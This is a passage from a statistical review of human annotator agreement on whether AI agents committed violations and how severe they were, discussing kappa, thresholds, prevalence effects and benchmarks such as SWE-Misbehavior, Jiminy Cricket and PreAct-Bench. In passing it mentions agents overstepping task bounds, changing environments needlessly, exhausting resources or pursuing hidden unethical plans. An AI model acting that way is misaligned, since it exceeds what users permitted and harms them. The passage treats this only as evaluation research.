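Suppose each trajectory has some degree of badness on a continuous scale. An annotator estimates it, with some error, and compares the estimate with personal thresholds. A trajectory below the first threshold gets a 0, one between the first and the second gets a 1, and so on. A yes/no label needs only the first threshold, while a scale from 0 to 3 needs three, and two annotators can place any of them differently.

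In an invented example, annotators C and D both perceive without error how bad each item is. Both label any item with badness above 1 a violation. C's thresholds for higher severity levels are 3 and 5, and D's are 2 and 4.

| True badness | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C's grade** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **D's grade** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

C and D always agree on presence, and neither ever grades a milder act above a worse one. They still give different grades to two of the five violations because they don't share a definition of each grade. Neither has misread anything, so reading more carefully wouldn't remove the disagreement.

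Error affects agreement differently. Suppose two other annotators share thresholds of 0, 2 and 4, but each judges badness with a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

| True badness | Chance of agreeing on presence | Chance of giving the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly harmless) | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 (mild) | 73% | 52% |
| 3 (moderate) | 99.7% | 52% |
| 7 (extreme) | almost 100% | 99.7% |

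Presence is hard to judge only near one threshold. The moderate violation is well above that threshold, so both annotators flag it, but it lies between two severity thresholds, and they give it the same grade only about half the time. Their lower agreement on grades is real and affects anyone who uses the grades. It doesn't show that severity is harder to perceive, because these annotators perceive how bad a violation is equally well for both questions.

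The model also treats badness as a single quantity, which it may not be. In the private-file case, one reader thought mostly about the small harm done and the other about the concealment. If they graded a dozen such cases, they might rank them in different orders, and then no adjustment of their thresholds would make their grades match.

### More grades, same annotators

The number of grades alone can move an agreement figure up or down. Suppose two annotators' sensed badness follows a normal distribution and correlates at 0.80. They first sort the trajectories into two equal halves, and then into four equal quarters:

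| | Two halves | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| **Unweighted kappa** | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| **Linear kappa** | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| **Quadratic kappa** | 0.59 | 0.73 |

With the same annotators, unweighted kappa falls because the two new boundaries between severity levels give them more places to disagree. Quadratic kappa rises because most of the new disagreements are between nearby levels.

This differs from the earlier example, in which annotators who were right 85% of the time had a higher kappa with five labels than with two. Those annotators had the same error rate however many labels they used, which might happen with unordered categories that are easy to tell apart. On a severity scale, though, each extra grade makes the grades narrower, so the error rate should go up.

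### The 29 trajectories that both annotators flagged

Of the 100 trajectories that annotators A and B graded in the previous section, both called 29 a violation. Keeping only those gives a table of severity alone:

| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 1** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| **A: 2** | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| **A: 3** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 10 | 12 | 7 | 29 |

Every measure falls steeply:

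| | All 100 | The 29 agreed violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact matches** | 74% | 48% |
| **Unweighted kappa** | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| **Linear kappa** | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| **Quadratic kappa** | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| **Ordinal alpha** | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The grades themselves have not changed. Quadratic kappa falls when the ratio of observed to expected disagreement rises, and here both parts of the ratio changed. Average observed disagreement rose from 0.35 to 0.62, because the 60 trajectories that both annotators graded 0, which contributed no disagreement, are now excluded. Expected disagreement fell from 1.72 to 1.12, because grades from 1 to 3 can't be as far apart as grades from 0 to 3. Either change alone would have lowered kappa to between 0.64 and 0.69, and together they lower it to 0.45.

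The fall in expected disagreement is an example of restriction of range. Agreement measures of this type compare annotators' errors with the spread of the items, so the same errors lower agreement more when the items are more alike. For example, if true differences between items have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 4/5, or 0.80. If removing the clear non-violations halved the true variance, the ICC would fall to 2/3, or 0.67, even though the errors had not changed. The threshold model gives a similar result. If two annotators' sensed badness correlates at 0.80 over all trajectories and half of them are violations, the correlation is only 0.60 over those that both annotators flag. If about a third are violations, it is 0.55.

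Both figures are correct. The 0.80 measures how well A and B agree when grading a mixed batch in which most agents did nothing wrong, and the 0.45 measures how well they agree when telling minor violations from serious ones. Some of the drop would occur with any annotators, so its size doesn't show how much harder severity is to judge.

The rule for choosing items also affects the agreement figures. If a researcher kept all 40 trajectories that at least one annotator flagged, and kept the 0s as scores, quadratic kappa would be 0.47, about the same as before, but unweighted kappa would be 0.08. This rule keeps every disagreement about presence but excludes every case where both annotators saw nothing wrong, so it necessarily lowers exact agreement.

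### When violations are rare

Restriction of range lowers agreement on severity. Rarity can lower agreement on presence, and Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Misbehavior*, provide an extreme case. Their benchmark tests whether coding agents overstep the bounds of a task, and it relies on a language model to detect four of its kinds of misbehaviour. To check such judges, three people independently labelled 200 agent runs, and the team compared the majority label with the labels from three models. Each cell gives raw agreement and then kappa:

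| Misbehaviour | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading too few or too many files** | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| **Not following the instruction** | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| **Needlessly changing the environment** | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| **Exhausting resources** | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

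Claude matched the human label on 98% of runs in each of the last two rows, but kappa was just below zero. Do and colleagues attribute such figures largely to prevalence. Violations of these two kinds were so rare that chance agreement was close to 100%.

The rarity of flagged violations can be worked out from the published percentages. For changes to the environment, only one set of counts fits all three judges' figures. People flagged 1 of 200 runs, while Gemini flagged 14, Claude 3 and DeepSeek 51, and no judge flagged the run that people did. For exhausted resources, people flagged 3 runs. Gemini flagged 10 and Claude 1, but neither flagged any of those 3, while DeepSeek flagged 105, including 2 of the 3.

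A kappa based on one violation is nearly meaningless as an estimate. If one of Claude's three flags had been on the run that people flagged, raw agreement would have risen from 98% to 99% and kappa from −0.01 to 0.50.

These kappas partly reflect real errors by the judges, which missed nearly all the violations that people found. DeepSeek's 48% raw agreement on exhausted resources comes from more than a hundred false alarms, which rarity can't explain. On following instructions, where failures weren't rare, the three judges had similar raw agreement, but only Gemini's kappa was clearly above zero. Do and colleagues also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, which suggests that it is hard to keep track of what an agent did.

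The statistician Jeroen de Mast argued in 2007 that kappa behaves paradoxically because it measures predictive association and not purely agreement. On this view, a kappa near zero is correct for judges whose flags barely predicted which runs people would flag, but someone who wants to know how often a judge's label will match a person's needs a different measure.

How much rarity lowers kappa depends on where annotators make their mistakes. Bland's calculation in the first section assumed that annotators are equally likely to err on every item. Under the threshold model, they err mostly on borderline cases, which is more plausible. When sensed badness correlates at 0.80, kappa for presence is 0.59 if half the trajectories are violations, 0.51 if a tenth are, 0.47 if a twentieth are and 0.37 if a hundredth are. Kappa falls less steeply than in Bland's calculation, but the drop is still large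 enough to obscure many of the differences that studies report.

A study of agents that rarely commit violations can therefore report a lower kappa for presence than for severity, especially if the violations range from trivial to disastrous. The same annotators could easily produce the opposite result in a study of agents that commit violations half the time, mostly in similar ways.

### Cutting a graded scale in two

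Researchers often turn grades into yes/no ratings before calculating agreement, and the cut itself affects the result. If two annotators' ratings follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ and a researcher cuts them at the median, then:

κ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

When severity ratings are cut at the median to mark violations as present or absent, a correlation of 0.90 between annotators becomes a kappa of 0.71, 0.80 becomes 0.59 and 0.60 becomes 0.41. Cutting anywhere else gives a lower kappa, as the figures for rare violations show. The same two annotators, with the same skill, can therefore have an ICC of 0.80 for severity and a kappa of 0.59 for presence.

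Cutting ratings into yes/no labels also wastes data. When the correlation is 0.80, a researcher needs about 4.5 times as many items to estimate it from yes/no labels as precisely as from the original ratings. Allan Donner and Michael Eliasziw analysed the choice between a continuous and a yes/no trait in 1994, and Emma Bartfay and Donner studied merging several categories into fewer in 2000.

Donner and Eliasziw (1997), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Inferences Concerning Interobserver Agreement for Multinomial Data*, proposed a way to use several cuts without muddling them. It replaces one overall coefficient with a series of nested yes/no questions, chosen in advance, whose results are statistically independent of one another. For severity, a natural series starts with whether there was a violation at all. Among the agreed violations, it then asks whether each was worse than minor, and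 among those that both annotators call worse than minor, whether each was serious. For A and B:

| Question | Trajectories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a violation? | 100 | 0.76 |
| Was it worse than minor? | 29 | 0.27 |
| Was it serious? | 13 | 0.22 |

This keeps agreement on presence from affecting the severity figures, unlike the cuts through the full scale in the previous section. However, each step leaves a smaller sample and a narrower range of ratings, and a kappa from only 13 trajectories is hardly worth reporting.

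One can estimate how much of the fall in kappa across the full-scale cuts comes from rarity by calculating the tetrachoric correlation for each cut. This is the correlation between annotators' sensed badness that would produce the observed table. It assumes that sensed badness is normally distributed, but unlike kappa, it doesn't fall merely because a label is rare.

| Cut | Above the cut (A, B) | Kappa | Tetrachoric correlation |
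|---|---|---|---|
| **0 against 1–3** | 34, 35 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| **0–1 against 2–3** | 18, 20 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| **0–2 against 3** | 5, 7 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

If the correlation had stayed at 0.93, kappa at the highest cut would have been about 0.66. Rarity therefore accounts for roughly a third of the fall from 0.76 to 0.47, and the rest looks like real extra disagreement about what counts as serious. But the evidence for that is very thin, because A and B both gave grade 3 to only three trajectories. If they had agreed on a fourth, with their totals unchanged, kappa at the highest cut would have been 0.65.

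### Strict annotators and inconsistent ones

Annotators can disagree because some are stricter than others or because they grade inconsistently. A researcher can correct for a steady bias by subtracting it from an annotator's grades, but can only average out inconsistency with more ratings or reduce it with better instructions. Agreement coefficients mostly combine these two sources of disagreement.

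A and B differ very little in strictness. On the 29 violations they agreed on, A's average grade is 1.76 and B's is 1.90, and correcting for this gap would remove only 3% of their squared disagreement. The rest comes from differences that vary from case to case. By contrast, correcting for strictness would have removed all the disagreement between the two annotators in the previous section, who always graded one step apart.

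With thousands of annotators who each see a few items, comparing averages doesn't work, because an annotator's average may be high simply because the items were bad. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s for exams and other tests with human judges, estimates both at once. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, used it to build a scale of hate speech. For each question that annotators answered about a comment, the model is:

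log(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment must be before people give it high grades on the question, α is how reluctant the annotator is to give high grades, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving from grade k − 1 to grade k. If the other terms add up to 0.5, an annotator choosing between grades k − 1 and k will pick k 62% of the time with an α of 0 and 38% of the time with an α of 1. Kennedy and colleagues call α "severity", a term from exam marking, where severe judges give low marks. On a scale of offensiveness, an annotator with a high α is therefore less likely to rate a comment as highly offensive.

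Changing α moves all of an annotator's thresholds up or down together, so the model can't represent C and D, who share their first threshold but place the others differently. Their disagreement would appear as a poor fit to the model, and so as inconsistency, even though each applied their own thresholds with perfect consistency. This seriously limits the model's use for comparing presence with severity, because an annotator may well be strict about what counts as a violation and relaxed about what counts as a serious one.

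The model can tell a strict annotator from one who received more hateful comments only if annotators rate some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator 26 comments. Twenty were new, and four annotators rated each of those. The other six came from a reference set chosen to illustrate different levels of hatefulness. Between 500 and 1,200 people rated each of these. Chains of shared comments therefore linked every annotator to every other, and every annotator saw comments from across the scale.

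The sampling also dealt with rarity and restricted range. The team estimated that under 1% of online comments are hate speech, so it oversampled comments that an earlier model had scored as very hateful or as supportive. This is a sensible way to study graders, but agreement on such a sample is weak evidence about agreement on ordinary comments, for the same reasons that apply to the 100 trajectories.

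*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a later version of the paper, reports a final dataset of 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. The comments' scores had a reliability of 0.94, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The estimates of annotators' strictness were equally reliable, so the differences in strictness were mostly real rather than a result of each person rating only 26 comments.

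The model detects inconsistency with a statistic called infit, which compares the randomness in an annotator's answers with the amount the model predicts. A value of 1 is normal, higher values mean more erratic answers, and a very low value suggests that the annotator favoured certain options regardless of the comment. Kennedy and colleagues removed annotators with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, along with those who too rarely noticed that a comment was about a social group. Together, these criteria removed 24% of annotators. Further checks, such as those for location, speed and extreme strictness, raised the total removed to 31.6% and left 7,619 annotators.

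They draw the radical conclusion that annotators don't need to give the same answers. Two people who differ greatly in strictness should answer differently, and each only needs to be consistent. They add that annotators can also agree because they share a bias. This is persuasive up to a point, and James cites a similar recommendation by Richie and colleagues to weight or calibrate annotators instead of assuming they are equally reliable. But the approach needs a linked design, many ratings and a willingness to discard nearly a third of the annotators. It also corrects strictness only relative to the other annotators, so it can't reveal whether the whole group is too harsh. In much practical work, a single reviewer decides whether an agent's violation is a 2 or a 3, and that grade is used uncorrected.

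Even after these corrections, neighbouring levels were hard to separate. The team had defined five levels of hate speech, from bias through hostility, dehumanisation and violence to genocide. Average scores for the reference comments rose with each level, but hostility and dehumanisation had similar scores, as did violence and genocide. The team considered merging each pair, and had already merged some answer options because annotators didn't distinguish them consistently.

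The data also show that votes about presence can only partly stand in for severity. Annotators were asked whether each comment was hate speech, and more of them said yes to worse comments, but the level of agreement on that question correlated only at 0.60 with the comment's score and explained 36% of its variation. Once a comment is bad enough for everyone to call it hate speech, the share of yes votes can't go any higher for a worse one.

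*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes another use of the strictness estimates. A model given both a text and an annotator's strictness can predict how that annotator would label the text, which preserves the disagreement between annotators instead of averaging it away.

### Annotators who separate violations but can't grade them

The Rasch approach assumes that all annotators share one scale of badness. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object that this treats differences in how people perceive severity as mere error. They assume only that a rater's scores tend to rise with the severity that rater perceives, and they measure two abilities separately. Both measures compare a rater's scores with a yes/no reference, which can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of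 the crowd.

Their measure of separation, weighted recall area, is equivalent to the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation. Their measure of ordering, monotonic precision area, concerns whether each step up the scale means something. For each score s, precision is the share of the items with that score that the reference counts as violations. The measure then uses:

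Y(s) = sum, over every lower score i, of [precision(s) − highest precision among scores 0 to i]

The result is the sum of Y over all scores divided by the largest possible total, with negative values set to 0, so it lies between 0 and 1. A rater's result is high if precision rises steadily with the score, and is reduced wherever a higher score is no more likely to indicate a violation than a lower one.

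For example, annotator A's grades for the 100 trajectories can be scored against B's yes/no judgments. B saw a violation in 9% of the trajectories that A graded 0, 75% of those graded 1, 92% of those graded 2 and all of those graded 3. A scores 0.80 for separation and 0.73 for ordering. Most of the ordering score comes from the jump between 0 and 1. Because B's judgments record only presence, precision is nearly at its ceiling by grade 2, which leaves little room to measure how well A tells a 2 from a 3. When the crowd supplies the reference, Mishra and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the crowd's scores at each point of the scale in turn and averaging the results.

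They tested the measures on simulated raters, 30 of whom scored 1,000 items from 0 to 4. When the raters shifted many of their scores downwards, their ordering scores barely changed but their separation scores fell considerably. Another group gave a 0 to everything except highly severe items, which got a random score above 0. This group's ordering scores dropped sharply, but its separation scores barely fell, and neither did standard measures such as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. This second group is an extreme version of annotators who can recognise a violation but don't know how to grade its severity.

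For real raters, Mishra and colleagues used a dataset in which members of the public scored AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, while five experts labelled each one safe or unsafe. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave the same label. The team compared the experts' labels with the most common score in each of five groups of raters. For sexual content, the groups scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on separation and between 0.34 and 0.45 on ordering. Scores were lower for violent content, at 0.50 to 0.55 on separation and 0.25 to 0.31 on ordering.

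The two measures have different chance baselines, so these results do not prove that people detect violations better than they grade them. A rater who used all five scores equally often and at random would get about 0 on ordering and 0.40 on separation. The separation scores of 0.50 to 0.55 for violent content are therefore only about 0.10 to 0.15 above chance. The experts' labels also record only presence, so the same ceiling that limited A may partly explain the low ordering scores.

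A second dataset, of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, is more informative because it allows raters to be compared on the same measure. Across groups of raters, Kendall's tau and similar statistics had correlations above 0.7 with separation but below 0.1 with ordering. Raters can therefore have a fairly high rank correlation on a scale that includes 0 even when their severity grades mean very little.

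## Agreement studies of agent behaviour

Very few studies have published annotator agreement on both whether an agent committed a violation and how severe it was. The two main studies have conflicting results. In one, agreement halved when annotators also had to grade severity. In the other, annotators agreed almost equally well on graded ratings and on yes/no versions of those ratings. Neither study measured agreement on severity alone, and some of the conflict comes from differences in how the teams calculated agreement.

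### How Jiminy Cricket grades an act

The study with the large drop reused the Jiminy Cricket text games, so its results depend partly on how the original labels were made. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code, labelling the lines where a player could do something morally relevant. They did this without watching an agent play. When an agent's action later triggers one of those lines, the game outputs the label.

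Each label combines a valence (good or bad), a target (others or the agent itself) and a degree from 1 to 3, which makes 12 possible labels. The examples of bad acts include:

| Degree | Bad for others | Bad for the agent itself |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | Torture, rape, killing a person | Death, maiming |
| **2** | Theft, injuring someone, killing an animal | A concussion, a risk of death |
| **1** | Trespassing, lying, rudeness, invading privacy | Minor discomfort, gambling, intoxication |

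Feeding a piranha is a good act of degree 1, helping someone altruistically is degree 2, and saving a life is degree 3. Intending to kill someone is a bad act of degree 2, and killing someone is degree 3.

The students graded acts by comparing them with these examples, and added new examples when an act differed enough from the existing ones. In the private-file case, this method would have narrowed the disagreement. Invading privacy and lying are both 1s and theft is a 2, so the reader who gave a 3 would have had no example to support that grade. The two readers could still have disagreed about whether copying a figure from someone's notes is theft.

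The rules also left little to disagree about when judging whether a violation occurred. The students marked an act if any of five moral traditions, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, treated it as relevant. They called it bad if any part of it was bad, even if the circumstances might outweigh that part, so breaking into a house was bad whatever the reason.

With so much settled in advance, agreement was high. Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios from three games. They agreed on valence and target in every scenario, and on the full label in 40 of the 42 (95%). Severity accounted for the lower figure, but two disagreements are weak evidence that it is harder to agree on, and neither percentage is corrected for chance. The check also didn't test the hardest part of judging presence, which is finding the scenarios in the code, because the annotators received them ready-made.

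The benchmark's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of all acts in an episode that are bad for others. A trespass, a theft and a killing would total 6. Good acts don't offset bad ones, and harm to the agent itself doesn't count. Agents that get further in a game have more chances to do wrong, so the team also divides the score by the percentage of the game completed. Human expert walkthroughs averaged 14.12, against 3.13 for an existing agent called CALM, but the experts finished the games and CALM completed less than 4%. Per percentage point completed, the experts scored 0.14 and CALM 0.85.

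### The same games judged by 71 people

For *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu's team randomly chose 210 moments that had one of the original labels. They showed crowd workers a transcript of each, containing the labelled action and the 15 actions before it, and collected five ratings per transcript from a pool of 71 workers.

The workers first decided whether the actions were morally salient, or mattered morally at all. If so, they ticked any of four boxes (good for others, good for self, bad for others, bad for self) and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 3. They had the original examples for every degree, but they were also told to use their best judgment and that no answer was right or wrong.

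| Judgment | Pairwise agreement | Alpha | Match with original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Morally salient or not** | 73% | not given | 81% |
| **Valence** | 83% | 0.30 | 67% |
| **Valence and target** | 70% | 0.30 | 50% |
| **Valence, target and intensity** | 35% | 0.17 | 24% |

The last row counts two workers as agreeing only if they match on valence, target and intensity together, so disagreement about the kind of act lowers the figure too. The fall from 70% to 35% is therefore not strong evidence that people disagree more about severity. The study gives no alpha for intensity alone.

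The published figures allow a rough estimate of agreement on intensity. Any pair of workers who matched on all three judgments also matched on valence and target, so half of the pairs who agreed on valence and target (35 out of 70) also agreed on intensity. With three grades, at least a third of pairs would match by chance, so an unweighted kappa for intensity among these pairs would be at most 0.25. It would be about 0.14 if the workers gave half the acts a 1, 40% a 2 and 10% a 3. Both values are lower than the 0.30 for valence, but the gap could be much smaller than it appears in the table. Similarly, about half of the matches with the original labels on valence and target also matched on intensity (24 out of 50).

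Ammanabrolu's team expected the drop in agreement because the workers had more answers to choose from. The alphas partly support this explanation. If the team calculated them from the same pairwise agreements, chance agreement was about 57% for valence and target and 22% for all three judgments. The workers' agreement was therefore 13 percentage points above chance in both cases. Alpha falls from 0.30 to 0.17 because 13 points is a smaller share of the possible improvement over chance when chance agreement is low.

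The counting rule also raises the agreement figures in the upper rows. Workers could tick several boxes, and the team counted two workers as agreeing on valence, or on valence and target, if their answers overlapped. If the player steals a treasure, one worker might tick "bad for others" and another might tick both "bad for others" and "good for self". They count as agreeing, although only one of them saw anything good in the theft. On valence, a worker who ticks both a good box and a bad box counts as agreeing with everyone who ticked anything. It is unclear from the paper whether the same lenient rule applies to the 35%, so part of the fall may come from stricter counting.

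Workers may also disagree because they judged a transcript of 16 actions as a whole. If the player trespasses in one turn and steals in another, one worker may give a 1 for the trespass and another a 2 for the theft. They then disagree on intensity even though both followed the examples correctly. This would also explain some of the mismatches with the original labels, each of which applies to a single line of code. The students who assigned those labels also judged each act without its context, whereas the workers saw what led up to it.

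Agreement on whether the actions mattered morally may have been very poor too. Two workers gave the same answer 73% of the time. If 81% of individual answers were "salient", they would have matched 69% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.12. The 81% may instead be the share of transcripts that most workers called salient. If 70% of individual answers were "salient", kappa would be about 0.36. Every transcript contained something that the original students had marked, so the workers had no clearly neutral ones to agree on. Salience covers good acts as well as bad ones, and the study has no agreement figure for whether the player did something wrong.

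The re-annotation shows that a combined label of valence, target and intensity was unreliable when crowd workers applied it to long transcripts, but it is much weaker evidence that severity was the main cause.

### Leaving severity out of the score

Ammanabrolu's team concluded that finer labels were noisier, so they scored agents on valence alone and ignored the severity and target of each act. They described agreement on valence as relatively high. The 83% agreement fits that description, but the alpha of 0.30 is far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, so a strict reader would have dropped valence as well.

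The team also calculated the scores with severity included, and no trend changed. The comparison covered five agents. NAIL follows hand-written rules, while CALM chooses among actions that a language model proposes. CMPS is CALM with a filter against immoral actions, and CMPS+ is the same agent with more training data. GALAD is the team's own agent, which learned to propose fewer harmful actions.

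| Agent | Harmfulness, without severity | Harmfulness, with severity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NAIL** | 2.74 | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| **CALM** | 2.35 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| **CMPS+** | 2.16 | 2.85 | 1.32 |
| **CMPS** | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| **GALAD** | 1.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

Including severity multiplies every agent's score by almost the same number, so the order can't change. This ratio only approximates an average severity grade, because the simpler score also ignores the target. Still, the similar ratios suggest that the agents committed a similar mix of minor and serious acts, mostly minor ones. GALAD's advantage over CMPS, the next best agent, also barely changes. Per percentage point of the game completed, GALAD did 25% less harm without severity and 25.4% less with it.

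Some reversals in individual games do not appear in the averages. In *Zork II*, CMPS has the lowest harmfulness score of the five agents when severity is excluded (1.24) and the second highest when it is included (2.27). A team that tested only on that game would have drawn opposite conclusions about CMPS from the two scores.

Accounting for severity can also change which agent does better. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* compared steering the CALM agent with a model of commonsense morality and with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is. The commonsense version had the lower immorality score overall, 1.90 against 2.44. On acts of degree 3 alone, such as killing a person, the pleasantness version did better, with 0.040 against 0.054.

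These most serious acts make up less than 3% of either total, so they barely affect a plain sum of degrees. The paper mentions that someone might weight acts like murder 100 times as heavily as theft. If degree 3 gets a weight of 200 and degrees 1 and 2 keep their usual weights of 1 and 2, the scores become about 5.4 for the commonsense version and 5.1 for the pleasantness version, which reverses their order.

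Dropping severity was therefore harmless for the overall ranking of Ammanabrolu's five agents, but this result mostly reflects which agents were compared. The 12 models that Li and colleagues tested ranked differently on misalignment rate and average severity. Safety testers have most reason to keep severity grades when an agent rarely does harm but occasionally does something terrible. In such cases, disagreement about a few grades can also change the result.

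### PreAct-Bench

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows no drop in agreement on graded ratings. Its trajectories are written plans of 5 to 10 steps. A language model generated them in pairs, one ethical and the other with a hidden unethical aim. In one unethical plan, a professor has to make grading consistent across several teaching assistants. The first six steps set up a rubric, calibration sessions and a final review under the professor's control. In the last two, the professor uses the review to raise the grades of chosen students without documenting the reasons.

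Annotators saw only the steps before the first overtly unethical one. For the professor's plan, they would have read about the rubric and the review but not the altered grades. At least two people rated each of 200 trajectories, 40 from each of five domains, on a scale from 0 (ethical) to 5 (completely unethical). All of them had a university degree, and those who rated the cybersecurity and legal plans had a background in the field. The team then reduced the ratings to yes/no labels and calculated alpha for both versions:

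| Domain | Alpha, yes/no labels | Alpha, 0–5 ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Academic** | 0.540 | 0.518 | −0.022 |
| **Cybersecurity** | 0.359 | 0.422 | +0.063 |
| **Law and contract** | 0.445 | 0.465 | +0.020 |
| **Politics** | 0.536 | 0.478 | −0.058 |
| **Daily life** | 0.439 | 0.464 | +0.025 |
| **Average** | 0.464 | 0.469 | +0.005 |

Annotators agree more on the graded ratings in three domains and less in two. None of these differences means much, because an alpha of about 0.46 from two annotators and 40 trajectories has a margin of error of roughly ±0.27. The averages are less noisy and show no large drop like the one in the Jiminy Cricket games.

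These results don't show that people agree as well on severity as on whether a violation occurred. The yes/no labels come from the same ratings, so annotators never judged the two separately. The instructions reserve 0 for ethical plans and use 1 to 5 for unethical ones, which suggests that the team made the labels by splitting the scale between 0 and 1. The 0.469 therefore measures agreement on the full scale, which combines whether a violation occurred with how severe it was. *PreAct-Bench* reports no figure for agreement on severity among the plans that both annotators considered unethical.

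Equal alphas may be a slightly bad sign for the grades. Under the threshold model in the previous section, a kappa of 0.464 from a cut through the middle of the ratings implies that the annotators' sensed badness correlates at about 0.67. An alpha that gives credit for near misses on six grades should then be a little above 0.6, well above the reported 0.469. But the paper doesn't state which distance function it used for the graded alpha, and 0.469 on six grades would be surprisingly good if near misses got no credit.

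It is also unclear what the ratings measure. The paper defines the scale as the likelihood that a plan will lead to malicious acts, from certainly ethical to certainly unethical, but its instructions to annotators describe degrees of wrongness, with 1 for minor concerns, 3 for multiple serious violations and 5 for a plan that is completely unethical and exploitative. An annotator who is fairly sure that the professor will nudge a few grades would rate the plan high on likelihood but low on wrongness. Another who thinks large-scale fraud is possible but improbable would do the reverse. If annotators read the scale differently, some of their disagreement is about what it means.

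The team also removed annotators with an F1 score below 0.3, which probably raised both alphas. F1 combines the share of unethical plans that an annotator caught with the share of their flags that were correct. If half the plans are unethical, an annotator who flags everything scores 0.67, so this rule removes people who flag too little and keeps people who flag too much. Because the rule is based on yes/no judgments, it may have raised the yes/no alpha more than the graded one. The paper doesn't report how many annotators the team removed.

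The team attributes the moderate agreement to real ethical ambiguity as well as annotation noise. That is plausible, since they deliberately removed suspicious wording from the early steps. But ambiguity about what a professor intends to do is different from ambiguity about how bad it is to inflate grades. The team also showed people some complete plans, where the wrongdoing was explicit, and reported how well these people recognised the unethical ones. Agreement on the severity of those plans would have been a better test of the common claim, but the paper doesn't report it.

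### Other human labels on agent runs

In 2026, annotators checking agent benchmarks mostly judged whether a run was safe, not how severe a violation was. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 four-turn trajectories safe or unsafe and agreed on 128, or 80%. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, two annotators labelled 216 trajectories safe, unsafe or execution failed and agreed on 210, or 97%. Both figures are raw agreement, so the difference may partly reflect how often each label occurred.

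In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled 198 outputs from phone-use agents as safe, unsafe or failed. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, had a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.85. This is good agreement, given that the team deliberately included 40 borderline cases. The kappa does not measure whether the experts would have agreed on which unsafe outputs were worst.

Some studies ask annotators what type of violation occurred, but not how severe it was. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe trajectories for *ATBench* (2026). Their labels matched the benchmark's final ones 84.7% of the time on the kind of real-world harm, and about 67% of the time on how the agent had failed. Agreement on the kind of harm doesn't imply agreement on its severity, because a privacy breach can expose one phone number or a hospital's entire records. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three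 people label each sample, but only on one question, such as whether an action was safe or what type of action it was. Researchers therefore can't compare how the same people answer two questions about the same sample.

People have graded agents' actions on a scale, but the published agreement is hard to use. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety of agents' tool calls from 0 to 3, and human and automatic scores were within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons. A run needs at least 2 to pass, so two scores can be within one point when one is a pass and the other a fail. Most agents in the study also passed most of the time, and scores that cluster near the top of a short scale will usually be close together. The figure compares people with a language model, so it doesn't measure how well people agree with one another.

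Sometimes a team uses yes/no labels to validate a severity scale. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as mental health counsellors, a language model graded harm from 1 to 5, and two experts marked 100 of the dialogues as harmful or not harmful. The team counted grades of 2 and above as harmful and found kappas of 0.33 to 0.39 between the model and the experts. It concluded that the severity scale captures clinically meaningful distinctions. But the experts never graded severity, so the check would have given the same result if the model had chosen at random among grades 2 to 5 for each dialogue it considered harmful.

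Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used three annotators to help validate a 1–10 score for how far a model exploits a user, for instance by encouraging someone to start smoking. But the items were single replies to users, which are much easier to take in than a long record of an agent's actions.

Only *PreAct-Bench* and the two studies of Jiminy Cricket seem to report human agreement on both a yes/no judgment and a graded one for agents. None of them reports a chance-corrected figure for severity among agreed violations. Adding a severity question to an existing safety audit would take little extra work, but the usual audits are too small to measure agreement on severity precisely. If two annotators match on 60% of grades and would match on 36% by chance, they need about 225 agreed violations to estimate kappa to within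 0.1. *LPS-Bench* had people read 216 trajectories in total, and many of those were presumably safe.

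## Agreement studies of abusive text, harmful prompts and moral rules

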